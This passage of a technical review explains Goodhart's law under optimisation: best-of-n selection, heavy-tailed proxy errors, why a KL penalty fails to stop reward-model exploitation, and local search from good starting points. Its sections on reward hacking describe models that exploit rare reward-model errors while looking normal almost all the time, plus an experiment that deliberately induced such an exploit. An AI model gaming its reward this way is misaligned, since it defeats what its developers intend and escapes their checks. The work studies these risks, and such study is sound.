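With this optimiser, halving the rare output's lead over the best output would double the strength needed for the rare output to overtake it. Best-of-n depends only on how the outputs rank, not on the margins between them. On the same three outputs, it raises acceptability to 0.844 at four draws and brings it below 0.743 from 19 draws onwards, however narrow the lead. A tiny scoring error at the top can therefore ruin a random search if it changes which output ranks first.

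A search can come to favor bad candidates even if only some of them score highly on the proxy. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) simulates a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate among those that pass a safety filter. Most candidates that pass are safe and have a true reward of 0.8. A few are unsafe, with a true reward of 0.2, and their proxy scores have a heavier upper tail. As the number of candidates rises from 1 to 8,192, the unsafe share of selections rises from 2.3% to 99.96%, and the average true reward falls from about 0.786 to 0.200. The unsafe share doesn't rise when the search chooses at random among the candidates that pass, so selecting on the proxy causes the increase.

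*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) identifies four patterns, which Wahi also lists: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. All four are possible when the correlation is zero. The target +U² improves steadily, and the target −U² declines immediately. In the example with one disastrous candidate in 1,000, the target rises and then falls, and in the mirror image of that example it falls and then rises.

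### The link to extremal Goodhart

A proxy that works on ordinary candidates and fails on extreme ones is the standard case of extremal Goodhart. *Goodhart Taxonomy* explains why past data may not show this failure. Very high proxy scores are rare in nature, so they can coincide with low target values without much weakening the observed correlation.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into two kinds. In model insufficiency, the relationship has the same form everywhere, but the model of it is too simple, for instance because it omits higher-order terms that were small in the observed range. Fitting a straight line to V = −U² is an example. In a change in regime, the relationship itself differs beyond some point, as when wind exceeds the speed that an instrument was built to measure and the readings come out too low. The rare candidates at U = 10 are a change in regime. Even a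 careful fit to the ordinary candidates would not predict them, because a line of slope 0.5 correctly describes every ordinary candidate.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal kind is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. In the example with one disastrous candidate in 1,000, going from five draws to ten lowers the expected target by only 0.07 points, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Going from ten to 100 lowers it by nearly four points, and going from 100 to 1,000 lowers it by more than 27.

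*Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests quantilisation as one remedy, which means picking at random from some top fraction of candidates instead of taking the one with the highest proxy score. In the same example, the rare bad candidates make up half of one percent of the top fifth, however many candidates the search examines. A random pick from the top fifth has an expected target of about 0.45, which is better than best-of-n achieves at any n. The expected target falls to about 0.01 for the top twentieth and about −3.8 for the top hundredth. The right fraction depends on how common the bad candidates are, which can't be determined from the proxy scores alone.

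## Proxies made of the target plus an independent error

Many proxies are flawed measurements of the target. A teacher's mark for an essay reflects the quality of the essay, but also the teacher's mood and the student's handwriting. The simplest model of such a proxy is

U = V + X,

where the error X is independent of the target V. This proxy always has a positive correlation with the target, because the covariance between U and V equals the variance of V. It approaches an uncorrelated proxy as the error grows. If the error has a heavy tail, the proxy can also come to behave like an uncorrelated one under strong selection, even when the error is usually small.

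### Normal errors

Suppose that V and X are both normal with mean zero and variances σV² and σX². The best straight-line prediction of V from U has a slope equal to their covariance divided by the variance of U, which is σV²/(σV² + σX²). Call this slope k. The remainder, V − kU, has zero correlation with U, and for normal variables that implies independence. The remainder therefore averages zero at every proxy score, which gives

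E[V | U = u] = u·σV²/(σV² + σX²).

The expected target rises with the proxy at every score, however high, but more slowly than the proxy does.

Suppose we change the bit-string task so that the proxy counts the ones in all 100 places. The target is still the number of ones in the last 50 places, and the error is now the number in the first 50. Both counts vary equally, so k is 1/2, and a string with u ones has u/2 of them in the target half on average. Best-of-1,000 finds a string with about 66 ones, which is about 16 more than a random draw has on average. About 8 of the extra ones are in the target half, and the other 8 are in the error half.

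A proxy made of the target plus an independent error is a case of regressional Goodhart. The search still helps, and in this model more draws always help more. A larger error makes k smaller without changing its sign, so the gain shrinks towards zero, which is the gain when the proxy is independent of the target.

### A lower limit on the target

When the error is independent of the target, selecting on the proxy can't lower the expected target below that of a random draw, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa give a short proof in *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a 2023 technical post. Suppose a search accepts only candidates with a proxy score of at least t. Candidates whose error equals some fixed x pass if their target is at least t − x. Discarding the lowest target values can't reduce the average of the rest, so the average target of those that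 pass is at least the base mean. This is true for every x, so it is true for all accepted candidates together.

The proof concerns a threshold, but it extends to best-of-n. If the runner-up scores s, the winner is a random draw from all possible candidates that score above s. The expected target under best-of-n is therefore an average of E[V | U > s] over the possible values of s, and none of these expectations is below the base mean. By the same reasoning, other results about high thresholds extend to large n, because the runner-up's score rises with n.

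### Heavy-tailed errors

With a normal distribution, the chance that a value above x also exceeds x + 1 falls as x grows. Fewer than 1% of the values that exceed four standard deviations also exceed five. With a power law, this chance rises. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, about half of the values above 4 exceed 5, and 97% of the values above 100 exceed 101. So when the error follows a power law and is already large, a slightly larger error is almost as likely.

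To see what this does to a search, suppose that half of all candidates are good, with V = 1, and half are bad, with V = −1. Let the error follow the power law just described, starting at x = 1. The proxy then has a correlation of 0.76 with the target. A good candidate scores at least t if its error is at least t − 1, while a bad one needs an error of at least t + 1. For any t of 2 or more, the ratio of good candidates to bad ones above the threshold is

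(t + 1)³/(t − 1)³.

The ratio is 27 to 1 at t = 2, about 3.4 to 1 at t = 5, and only 1.06 to 1 at t = 100. The good candidates' two-point advantage hardly matters when a candidate needs an error near 100 to pass.

| n | Chance that the winner is good | Expected target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 92% | 0.84 |
| 100 | 80% | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 67% | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 58% | 0.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 52% | 0.04 |

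*Random search when the proxy equals the target plus a power-law error.*

The search works best with about seven draws. Beyond that, more draws make the result worse, but never worse than a random draw. With a million draws, the winner is nearly as likely to be bad as good, much as if the proxy were independent of the target.

This cannot be predicted from the correlation of 0.76 alone, since a normal error with the same variance would produce the same correlation and a very different outcome. Among roughly the top one in 8,000 candidates by proxy score, more than 42% are bad with the power-law error, compared with about one in 70,000 with the normal error.

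### Thomas and Kwa's theorem

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves a general version of this result. If V and X are independent, then

E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

provided that three conditions hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. If X₁ and X₂ are two independent draws of the error, P(X₁ + X₂ > x)/P(X > x) approaches 2 as x grows.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X. For some p > 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows.

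The second condition is slightly stronger than having a heavy tail. The number 2 appears because a very large sum of two subexponential errors almost always comes from one very large error, which could be either of the two. Power laws, log-normal distributions, and distributions whose tails fall like e^(−√x) satisfy the condition. The normal distribution doesn't, because a high sum of two normal values is much more likely to come from two moderately large values than from one enormous value.

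The third condition requires the tail of the target V to be sufficiently lighter than that of the error X. With power laws, the theorem applies only if the target's exponent exceeds the error's by more than 1. Suppose the gap is smaller, with P(X > t) falling like t^(−3) and P(V > t) like t^(−3.5). Above a high threshold t, nearly all the selected candidates have high scores because of error, and the share whose high scores come from an exceptional target falls roughly like 1/√t. But each candidate in that share has a target of about t or more, so together they add an amount of the order of √t to the average. The expected target therefore grows without limit as the threshold rises.

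The proof divides the candidates that pass a high threshold t into four groups according to the size of V. Three of these groups are too rare to matter. In one, V is very negative, so the error X must be even larger to reach t. In another, V is itself close to t or above it, which is rare because V has the lighter tail. In the third, a fairly large V and a fairly large X together reach t, which is less likely than a single huge error.

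That leaves the candidates with ordinary target values and a huge error. Among these, selection multiplies the frequency of each target value v by P(X > t − v)/P(X > t). For the 1/x³ error at t = 100, this factor is 1.03 for a good candidate and 0.97 for a bad one, so selection hardly changes their proportions. With a light-tailed error, even a small advantage in the target greatly raises a candidate's chance of passing a high threshold. For a standard normal error, the factor for v = 1 is about 15,000 at a threshold of only 10.

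The post also proves a converse. If P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) approaches zero for the error X, as it does for normal errors, and the target V has a finite mean but no upper limit, then the expected target grows without limit as t rises. The same is true if the error is bounded, because then only a high target can produce a sufficiently high score.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tested both results by simulating best-of-n for n up to 65,536, with 100 trials at each setting. The target had a standard deviation of 2 and, in all but one case, the error had a standard deviation of 1, which gives a correlation of 0.89 between proxy and target. With normal errors, the target rose throughout. They also tried six combinations of a target distribution with a log-normal or Student t error. In five of these, the target peaked between 100 and 1,000 draws and then declined,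 and in the sixth it peaked much later. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, the target never rose noticeably above its base mean.

Convergence to these limits can be slow. In the good-and-bad example, the expected target falls roughly in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes about eight times as many draws. A search of realistic size may therefore stop well short of the limit given by the theorem.

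### Negative correlation among the top scorers

El-Mhamdi and Hoang study the same additive model, but ask how the proxy and the target correlate among the candidates with the highest proxy scores. For normal errors, this correlation falls towards zero very slowly and stays positive. For exponential errors and a target spread evenly between 0 and 1, it becomes exactly zero beyond a certain score. The expected target then levels off, but it can do so at a high value. If the error's standard deviation is 1/256 of the target's, the expected target levels off at about 0.99.

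Power-law errors can make the correlation negative, because an error known to exceed a large value tends to exceed it by a lot, and by more when the value is larger. In the good-and-bad example, an error that exceeds x averages 1.5x. A good candidate with a score of at least 20 has an error of at least 19, so its score averages 28.5 + 1 = 29.5. A bad one has an error of at least 21, so its score averages 31.5 − 1 = 30.5. Among candidates that score at least 20, the bad ones therefore score higher on average.

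This result is compatible with Thomas and Kwa's, though it looks more alarming. A negative correlation among the top candidates means that further selection lowers the expected target from its current level. That level is still above the base mean, because the candidates already selected include more good ones than bad ones. In the example, candidates scoring at least 20 have an average target of 0.15, and raising the threshold to 100 reduces it to 0.03. As the threshold rises further, the average approaches zero without going below it. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own curves for a bounded target and a power-law error, the expected target likewise rises, falls sharply, and ends at the value it has with no optimisation.

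A search that goes too far loses most of what a shorter search would have gained, but it does no worse than a random draw. A commenter on Thomas and Kwa's work therefore objected to the word "catastrophic", because returning to the starting point isn't very bad. Thomas and Kwa replied that they had in mind "catastrophic forgetting", the machine learning term for a model completely losing an earlier skill when it learns a new one.

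El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that, when errors follow a power law, keeping a fraction of candidates smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive, where ρ is the overall correlation between proxy and target. This threshold is nearly half for ρ = 0.9 and 14% for ρ = 0.99. Safely keeping only the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

This rule of thumb comes from their analysis of a bounded target, and it is too pessimistic for some other targets. In one of their examples, the target also follows a power law, with a thinner tail than the error, and there is no decline until the search keeps only about one candidate in four million. If the target has the thicker tail, the correlation among the top candidates approaches 1 as selection gets stronger, so the proxy becomes more reliable.

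They also report that, with a bounded target and log-normal errors, the expected target rises, falls, and then rises again to a new high. They could only calculate this curve numerically, and they warn that the calculation may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that it can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and a bounded target has no tail.

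### Why a KL penalty doesn't prevent the effect

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually try to prevent over-optimisation with a penalty. Instead of maximising the expected proxy score alone, they maximise

E[U] − β·KL,

where KL is the divergence of the trained model from the original one, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a model close to the original will produce familiar outputs, on which the reward model is accurate. Kwa and colleagues prove that this hope can fail if the proxy is heavy-tailed. In that case some models achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

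With the 1/x³ error, errors above one million have a probability of 10^(−18) and average 1.5 million. If training raises their probability to 10^(−5) and otherwise leaves the model as it was, the average error rises by 15, which is far more than the whole range of the target in the good-and-bad example. The divergence is only about 10^(−5) × ln(10^13), or 0.0003 nats, compared with 0.19 nats for best-of-two.

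More generally, raising the probability of errors above t to c/t adds at least about c to the average score and requires a divergence of at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)). For a heavy-tailed error, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the required divergence shrinks to zero as t increases. For an exponential error, the logarithm is proportional to t, so moving to more extreme outputs does not reduce the divergence.

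If the target V is light-tailed, a tiny divergence can change its average only slightly, so the model does about as well as the original on the target while scoring extremely high on the proxy. The earlier post *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* adds that such a model would be hard to detect, because it would behave exactly like the original almost all the time.

Random search can't exploit heavy tails in this way. Because it only ranks candidates, best-of-n can multiply the probability of any output by at most n, whatever its score. In the example above, training multiplied the probability of extreme errors by 10^13. As an alternative to the KL penalty, the 2024 post recommends a similar limit for training, which caps how much it can change the odds of any action. The post also suggests keeping the reward within fixed bounds. Kwa and colleagues point out a drawback of bounds when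 the target itself is heavy-tailed. Clipping a stock-trading system's reward, for example, would remove its incentive to pursue very large gains or avoid very large losses.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, training is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which might allow the target to rise. They worry more about the common practice of adjusting β to hold the divergence near a set value. Once the reward is large, making rare exploits more extreme and ordinary answers worse could raise the average reward without increasing the divergence.

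They also produced the effect deliberately by training Pythia 1B, a small language model, on a proxy equal to the target, a reward model's score, plus a heavy-tailed bonus for using the word "the". Despite a KL penalty aimed at 0.5 nats, the model ended up filling its answers with "the", and the proxy score passed one billion. Since the experimenters built in the heavy tail, this shows only that training can find the exploit when there is one.

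### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Nobody can observe the error directly, so they measured the distribution of the reward. A light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error but doesn't prove it, because heavy tails in the target and the error could in principle cancel.

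They gave both models 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process), each 1,024 tokens long. They also had Starling score 16,000 shorter texts written by Llama 7B-chat, a conversational model. They compared the rewards with normal and exponential distributions, and used the Hill estimator, a statistic that settles at a steady value if the tail follows a power law. Pythia's rewards and Starling's rewards for the Llama texts looked approximately normal. The Llama texts are the more relevant case because they resemble what a language model would produce. Starling's rewards for random tokens were harder to classify and included one outlier.

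Sampling reveals little about extremely rare inputs, so they also searched for high-scoring inputs with Accelerated Coordinate Gradient, a method designed to find text that breaks a model's safeguards. The best input scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, and its probability under Llama was around e^(−1,340). A model that produced it 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, and its KL divergence from Llama would be more than 13 nats. In the theorem, by contrast, a model can get enormous rewards with very little KL divergence.

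This evidence comes from two fairly small models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible inputs. Strictly, no distribution over a finite set of inputs can be heavy-tailed, so the practical question is whether the rewards look heavy-tailed over the range that matters. The 2024 post predicts heavier tails when rewards depend on real-world outcomes. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed, and learning systems that exploit bugs in physics simulators sometimes get scores thousands of times higher than normal.

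Other researchers had already shown in experiments that optimising a small reward model too hard eventually reduces the true quality of the answers. But according to the theory, that shouldn't happen if the error is light-tailed and independent of the target. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent.

### When the error depends on the target

Critics of the additive model most often reject its assumption that the error is independent of the target. A reviewer may judge ordinary research proposals well but be badly misled by one written to manipulate its readers. The error then depends on the kind of proposal, and the true value may too. Ambitious proposals could also vary more in quality and be harder to evaluate.

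In reply, one of the theorem's authors defended independence as a reasonable assumption for a toy model. Some features of a proposal raise its rating by making it better, while others, such as sophisticated words or an optimistic tone, raise its rating without improving it. These two kinds of feature might vary more or less separately, but the authors don't claim that they do in practice. The 2024 post describes independence as the weakest part of their earlier work, and the result about the KL penalty doesn't assume it. The theorems about high thresholds still do, and Kwa and colleagues warn that weakening the assumption in the obvious ways makes those theorems false.

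One such attempt requires only that the error be light-tailed and average zero at every value of the target. The paper's counterexample has a standard normal target. The error is normal with variance 4 when the target lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. If the error had that variance everywhere, the expected target would grow without limit. Here it doesn't, because a high score is far more likely to come from an ordinary target and a large error than from a huge target and no error. The paper gives the limit of the expected target as 0, but it is 1, since among the candidates with errors, those with targets near 1 need the smallest errors to reach a high score. The example still supports the paper's point, because making the proxy perfectly accurate for the best and worst candidates turns an unlimited gain into a limited one.

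If the error depends on the target, there is also no lower limit on the expected target after selection. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* constructs a proxy that is unbiased at every target value but still leads to results worse than random. Its error is equally likely to be positive or negative but is larger for worse candidates, so high thresholds admit very bad candidates with large positive errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that selection can fail this way even when the error has the same mean and variance at every target value. In their example, the error's tail is slightly heavier for worse candidates, and the expected target falls without limit as selection gets stronger.

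Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, work out two dependent cases in detail. In the first, the target and the error are jointly normal with covariance c. For a high threshold t,

E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(σV² + c)/(σV² + σX² + 2c).

If the target varies more than the error, the fraction is always positive, and strong selection raises the target without limit, as it does under independence. If the error varies more, the fraction can be zero or negative. With σV² = 1 and σX² = 4, a covariance of −1 between target and error makes the proxy uncorrelated with the target, and the search has no effect on the target. At a covariance of −1.5, the fraction is −1/4, so the target falls by one point for every four that the proxy gains. An additive proxy can therefore be exactly uncorrelated with a varying target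 only if the error tends to offset the target.

In their second case, the target follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error follows a power law but tends to be largest when the target is smallest. As the threshold rises, the expected target falls to 0, its minimum. It falls at the same rate as the share of candidates that pass, so among the top one in 27,000 the average target is about 1/27,000. At a given threshold, a lighter-tailed error makes the target fall faster, as they stress, but it also makes the threshold harder to pass. If a search keeps a given fraction of candidates, the error's tail doesn't affect the outcome in the limit.

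Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw on these results in *Take Goodhart Seriously* to argue that developers should limit how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI systems. They consider it plausible that under strong optimisation the proxy and the developer's goal become negatively correlated by default, because the gap between them is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They add that nobody can predict where the decline will begin.

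The second claim has good support in the additive model, where the turning point depends on the tail of an error that nobody observes directly. The first is harder to assess because the theorems establish what follows from each kind of tail but not which kind is common, and Kwa and colleagues' measurements suggest light tails. A negative correlation among top scorers is also less serious than it sounds if the error is independent, because the target's average then stays at or above its base mean. The unlimited losses that Maier and colleagues fear require an error that depends on the target, with an upper tail that is heaviest where the target is worst.

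## Local search from a starting point that is already good

Best-of-n draws every candidate fresh, so it has no existing solution to make worse. Much real optimisation instead starts with something that already works, such as a program or a business, and changes it step by step. If the starting point is much better than a random candidate, optimising a proxy can destroy most of that advantage, even when the proxy is independent of the target.

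Suppose a search on the bit-string task starts from a string with all 50 target bits set to one and 25 ones in the proxy half, so the target is at its maximum and the proxy is at its average. The outcome depends on how the search generates changes and which ones it keeps.

### Replacing the start with a fresh draw

Plain best-of-n ignores the starting string, so its winner averages 25 on the target for every n. A gentler version keeps the start until a fresh string beats it on the proxy. A fresh string has more than 25 ones in its first half with probability 0.444. The start therefore survives n draws with probability 0.556^n, and the expected target is

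25 + 25 × 0.556^n.

That is 39 after one draw and 25.1 after ten. In any one run, the whole drop happens at the first replacement, because the new string's proxy score carries no information about its target half. Later replacements change the string but not the average target score. A new string matches the starting string on the target with probability 2^(−50), so in practice the search never recovers the loss.

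### One flip at a time

Local random search flips one of the 100 bits at a time, and its usual rule, which accepts ties, keeps every flip in the target half. If the target half has V ones, the next flip turns a one into a zero with probability V/100 and a zero into a one with probability (50 − V)/100. The expected target after that flip is

V + (50 − V)/100 − V/100 = 0.98V + 0.5.

Subtracting 25 from both sides shows that the expected distance from 25 shrinks by 2% per step. The search starts 25 points above, so after t steps the expected target is

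25 + 25 × 0.98^t.

In the proxy half, the search rejects every flip that turns a one into a zero. A zero there lasts until the search first picks it, so it remains after t steps with probability 0.99^t. The expected proxy score is therefore 50 − 25 × 0.99^t.

| Attempted flips | Expected proxy | Expected target, ties accepted | Target, strict rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 27.4 | 45.4 | 50 |
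| 35 | 32.4 | 37.3 | 50 |
| 100 | 40.8 | 28.3 | 50 |
| 200 | 46.7 | 25.4 | 50 |
| 380 | 49.5 | 25.0 | 50 |

*Local random search from a string with a perfect target half.*

The target falls faster than the proxy rises. It loses half its advantage in about 34 steps, and by then the proxy has made less than a third of its eventual gain.

The two halves don't conflict in this task, so the target falls only because high values are rare. Of the 2^50 ways to fill the target half, one has 50 ones and about 126 trillion have exactly 25. At 50 ones, every flip in the target half lowers the target. At 40, four flips in five lower it, and at 25, a flip is equally likely to raise or lower it. The same search would raise a target half of all zeros towards 25 at the same rate. Averaged over random starts, the target doesn't change, which agrees with the result for independent quantities.

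Physicists use this process as a model of diffusion. In Tatiana and Paul Ehrenfest's 1907 version, particles hop at random between two containers. If all the particles start in one container, the numbers even out, although no force pushes them towards the other.

### Strict acceptance

The strict rule keeps a flip only if the proxy rises, so it rejects every flip in the target half, and the target stays at 50 for as long as the search runs. The proxy climbs just as fast as it does when ties are accepted, because every flip in the proxy half either raises or lowers the proxy, and both rules treat those flips the same way. Accepting ties therefore lowers the target by 25 points here without making the proxy rise any faster.

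Accepting ties is useful on other proxies. Suppose the proxy split its 50 places into 25 pairs and gave a point only for each pair of ones. No single flip in a pair of zeros would raise the score, so the strict rule would never change that pair. A search that accepts ties could flip one zero, then the other, and gain the point. Theorists call a region of constant score a plateau, and *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateau Functions* (2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm on a plateau as performing "an unguided random walk". On the original proxy, all the possible target halves form one large plateau, and the walk across it leads away from a good start.

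The strict rule protects the target only if the target bits have exactly no effect on the proxy. Suppose the proxy also adds 0.001 for each bit that is on among 25 of the target bits, and subtracts 0.001 for each bit that is on among the other 25. Its correlation with the target is still exactly zero, and best-of-n still leaves the target's average at 25, because at every proxy score, strings with V target bits on are as common as strings with 50 − V on. But strict local search accepts any gain, however small, so it now turns off penalised bits and never turns them back on. The expected target after t steps is 25 + 25 × 0.99^t, which is about 34 after 100 steps and eventually falls to 25.

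One fix is to subtract half a point from the search's score for every bit that differs from the starting string. A useful flip in the proxy half then still gains half a point, while any flip in the target half loses about half a point, so the target stays at 50 under either acceptance rule. This works because the penalty is far larger than the proxy gain from an unwanted change and far smaller than the gain from a wanted one.

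### Several flips at once

A strict search can also damage the target if it changes several bits in one step. Suppose an attempt flips each bit independently with probability p. The search accepts or rejects the attempt based only on the proxy half, but accepting it also keeps the flips in the target half. Each accepted attempt therefore multiplies the target's expected distance from 25 by 1 − 2p.

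With p = 0.01, an attempt flips one bit on average, and each accepted attempt reduces the remaining advantage by 2%. The proxy can gain at most 25 points and every acceptance gains at least one, so the search accepts at most 25 attempts. The expected target therefore ends no lower than 25 + 25 × 0.98^25, which is about 40. If the search accepted ties, the number of acceptances would have no limit, because it would keep accepting changes to the target half even after the proxy was perfect.

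Larger changes remove more of the advantage per acceptance. With p = 0.1, four acceptances remove more than half of it. With p = 1/2, the multiplier is zero, because flipping each bit with probability 1/2 produces a fresh random string. Local search with p = 1/2 is therefore the same as fresh random search.

### Targets that people already keep high

The bit-string calculation supports the standard reply to the argument that, by symmetry, optimising an unrelated proxy can't be expected to lower an arbitrary target. Local search moves both V and its opposite, 50 − V, towards 25, so V falls because it starts at 50 while its opposite starts at 0. Targets that people care about tend to start high because people have worked to raise them, so an unrelated project that disturbs the world has more ways to lower them than to raise them.

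Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, build a method on this asymmetry. They argue that a robot usually starts in a place that people have already arranged to suit themselves, so acting is more likely to ruin it than doing nothing. In their simplest example, Alice tells a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase on the way. The instruction gives no reward for breaking the vase, but the shortest path runs over it, so a robot that optimises only the instruction breaks it.

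Their algorithm uses the intact vase as evidence. Alice has been walking about the room, and most careless routes would have broken the vase, so she probably cares about it. The robot combines that inference with its instruction and walks around the vase. The same reasoning lets it tell wanted changes from unwanted ones. In another test, Alice has used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot infers that it should supply the next battery.

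Simpler rules that penalise change did worse on some of these tests. A robot penalised for any deviation from the initial state immediately broke a moving toy train, because a broken train stays in the same place. The half-point penalty in the bit-string task is similar, but it works only because nothing in that task changes unless the search changes it.

Shah and colleagues also show that the robot can't always infer what makes a good starting state good. In one room, the vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken, so its survival is no evidence that she protected it, and the robot breaks it. Their demonstrations also assume that the robot knows how its environment works and that a person has listed the relevant features, which they call unrealistic.

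The reply to the symmetry argument applies only to targets whose current value is well above what random disturbance would produce. A target that nobody has tried to raise, such as the ratio of bicycles on the moon to flying horses, has no such advantage to lose.

### Capable agents and uninformed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed, poorly specified objective tends to do worse than one that acts at random. In their model, an agent chooses a policy, the environment turns the policy into an outcome, and a true reward between −1 and 1 measures the outcome's value to the designer. The agent knows the environment perfectly but maximises a proxy reward that the designer specified in advance.

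The paper compares an uninformed policy with an uninformed reward function that a fully informed agent optimises. Neither the policy nor the reward function contains information about the environment or the true reward. The best expected true reward from an uninformed policy is the contemporary value, which the paper interprets as the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent. The best expected true reward from optimising an uninformed reward function is the primordial value. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between these two values.

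This definition matters only if the primordial value is far below the contemporary one. Marklund and colleagues assume and illustrate this gap but do not derive it. They imagine a humanoid robot controlled by a random neural network, which would fall over and lie harmlessly on the ground. A superintelligent robot that maximised a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to produce the highest-scoring images, and the result would probably suit nobody.

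This is compatible with the result that selecting on an independent proxy does not change the target's expected value, as a small example shows. Suppose that 999 in every 1,000 policies leave the world as it is, which is worth 1. The rest are split equally among 999 unusual outcomes, each worth 0. Each of the 1,000 outcomes gets a random proxy score that does not depend on its value.

A random policy is worth 0.999 on average. An agent that can bring about any outcome picks the one with the highest score. That outcome is the present state of the world only one time in 1,000, so the agent's choice is worth 0.001 on average. Best-of-n random search over policies falls in between. Averaged over the random scores, it is worth 0.995 for n = 10, 0.63 for n = 1,000 and 0.01 for n = 100,000.

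The proof for independent quantities doesn't apply here, because all the policies that preserve the present world share one score. Drawing more than one of them doesn't make that score any more likely to be the highest, while each newly drawn unusual outcome adds another score that could exceed it. Once the scores are fixed, the proxy and the target are no longer independent over policies. In a typical case, a few hundred unusual outcomes outscore the present world, so a very high score always means a worthless outcome. If each policy instead had its own independent score, best-of-n would be worth 0.999 for every n.

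An uninformed reward function in this sense is one chosen without knowledge of what is valuable. Independence over the base distribution is a property of the function itself, so a function chosen in ignorance can easily lack it. Value can also fall when the proxy doesn't favour bad outcomes. The capable agent gets the average value over outcomes, as opposed to policies, just as the local search ends at the average of 25. The loss comes from giving up a starting point far above that average. Marklund and colleagues note that performance can be much worse than the primordial value, for example if the agent maximises the negative of the true reward.

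Their own toy problem produces the gap differently. Each policy leads to a different outcome, yet the share of policies that are safe is larger than the share of attainable outcomes that are safe. This is possible because both sets are infinite. If they were finite, the one-to-one match between policies and outcomes would make the two shares equal. The example of the 1,000 outcomes doesn't need infinite sets because many policies lead to the same harmless result, as with the falling robot.

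### How much a safe objective must specify

The main theorem in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concerns proxies that contain some information about the true reward. It sets a minimum on the number of bits that a proxy must carry if a fully capable agent is to stay above the catastrophe threshold. The minimum is the product of two factors,

(1/p) × D.

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one specified outcome. D is the KL divergence between two coin flips, one whose probability of heads equals the threshold and one whose probability of heads equals the primordial value plus half its standard deviation. D grows as safe outcomes get rarer. The factor 1/p appears because the agent may be unable to reach a particular safe outcome, so the proxy has to rank enough safe outcomes highly that at least one is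 likely to be attainable.

If the threshold is 0.5, the second coin's probability is 0.01, and p is one in a million, then D is about 2.3 bits and the minimum is 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes. That is a modest amount of data, so the theorem is alarming only if the true numbers are far more extreme, as Marklund and colleagues think they are. They suggest that, for an agent that maintains software, specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. For D to reach one terabyte with the same threshold, the second coin's probability would have to be around 2^(−16 trillion).

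The theorem also assumes that rewards are independent and identically distributed across outcomes, so learning that one outcome is good gives no information about any other, however similar. This is the most questionable assumption, since designers train reward models on examples hoping that the models will generalise. A second theorem lets the agent generalise perfectly within known groups of outcomes, but not between them, and replaces p with the probability of reaching a group. The paper argues that this probability would often still be tiny, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. It leaves other forms of generalisation to later work.

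The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. In a world that people have shaped, good outcomes may be easier to reach than bad ones, as a well-run factory makes good products easier to produce than dangerous ones. The opposite is also possible, and the theorem covers neither case.

The same paper proves that weak optimisation can help even when the proxy carries very little information. The agent maximises the proxy with a KL penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies. If those policies are not all equally good in practice, then for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy within that limit and some strength of optimisation beat the contemporary value. The paper calls this result Goldilocks' Law. The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus independent normal noise. With this proxy,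 the first small increase in optimisation pressure raises the true reward in proportion to how much that reward varies among the starting policies. The law guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists, so a given proxy may not be suitable.

### Garrabrant's question about equal proxy scores

A search from a good start can lower the target just by moving away from it. In 2019 Scott Garrabrant asked, in a form that an experiment can answer, whether local search is worse than random sampling even when neither has an advantage at the start. The experiment takes two groups of random points and improves one group by local search on the proxy U. It then keeps only the points from both groups whose proxy scores lie in the same narrow, high band, and compares the two groups' average target V.

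Comparing points with the same proxy score separates the strength of the optimisation from its method. Best-of-n selects random samples on the proxy alone, so its winners with score u have the same average target value, E[V | U = u], as all random points with that score. Local search moves points, so it can reach points with score u that are quite unlike typical random points with that score.

Garrabrant compared two procedures that use human approval to check AI designs. In one, an AI system designs rockets to meet a written specification, and people sample its designs until they approve of one. In the other, the system also optimises for the predictions of an accurate model of human approval. He suspected that approval is a good proxy for value when people sample designs, even in large numbers, but a bad one when local search has shaped the designs to win approval. He based this suspicion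 partly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network.

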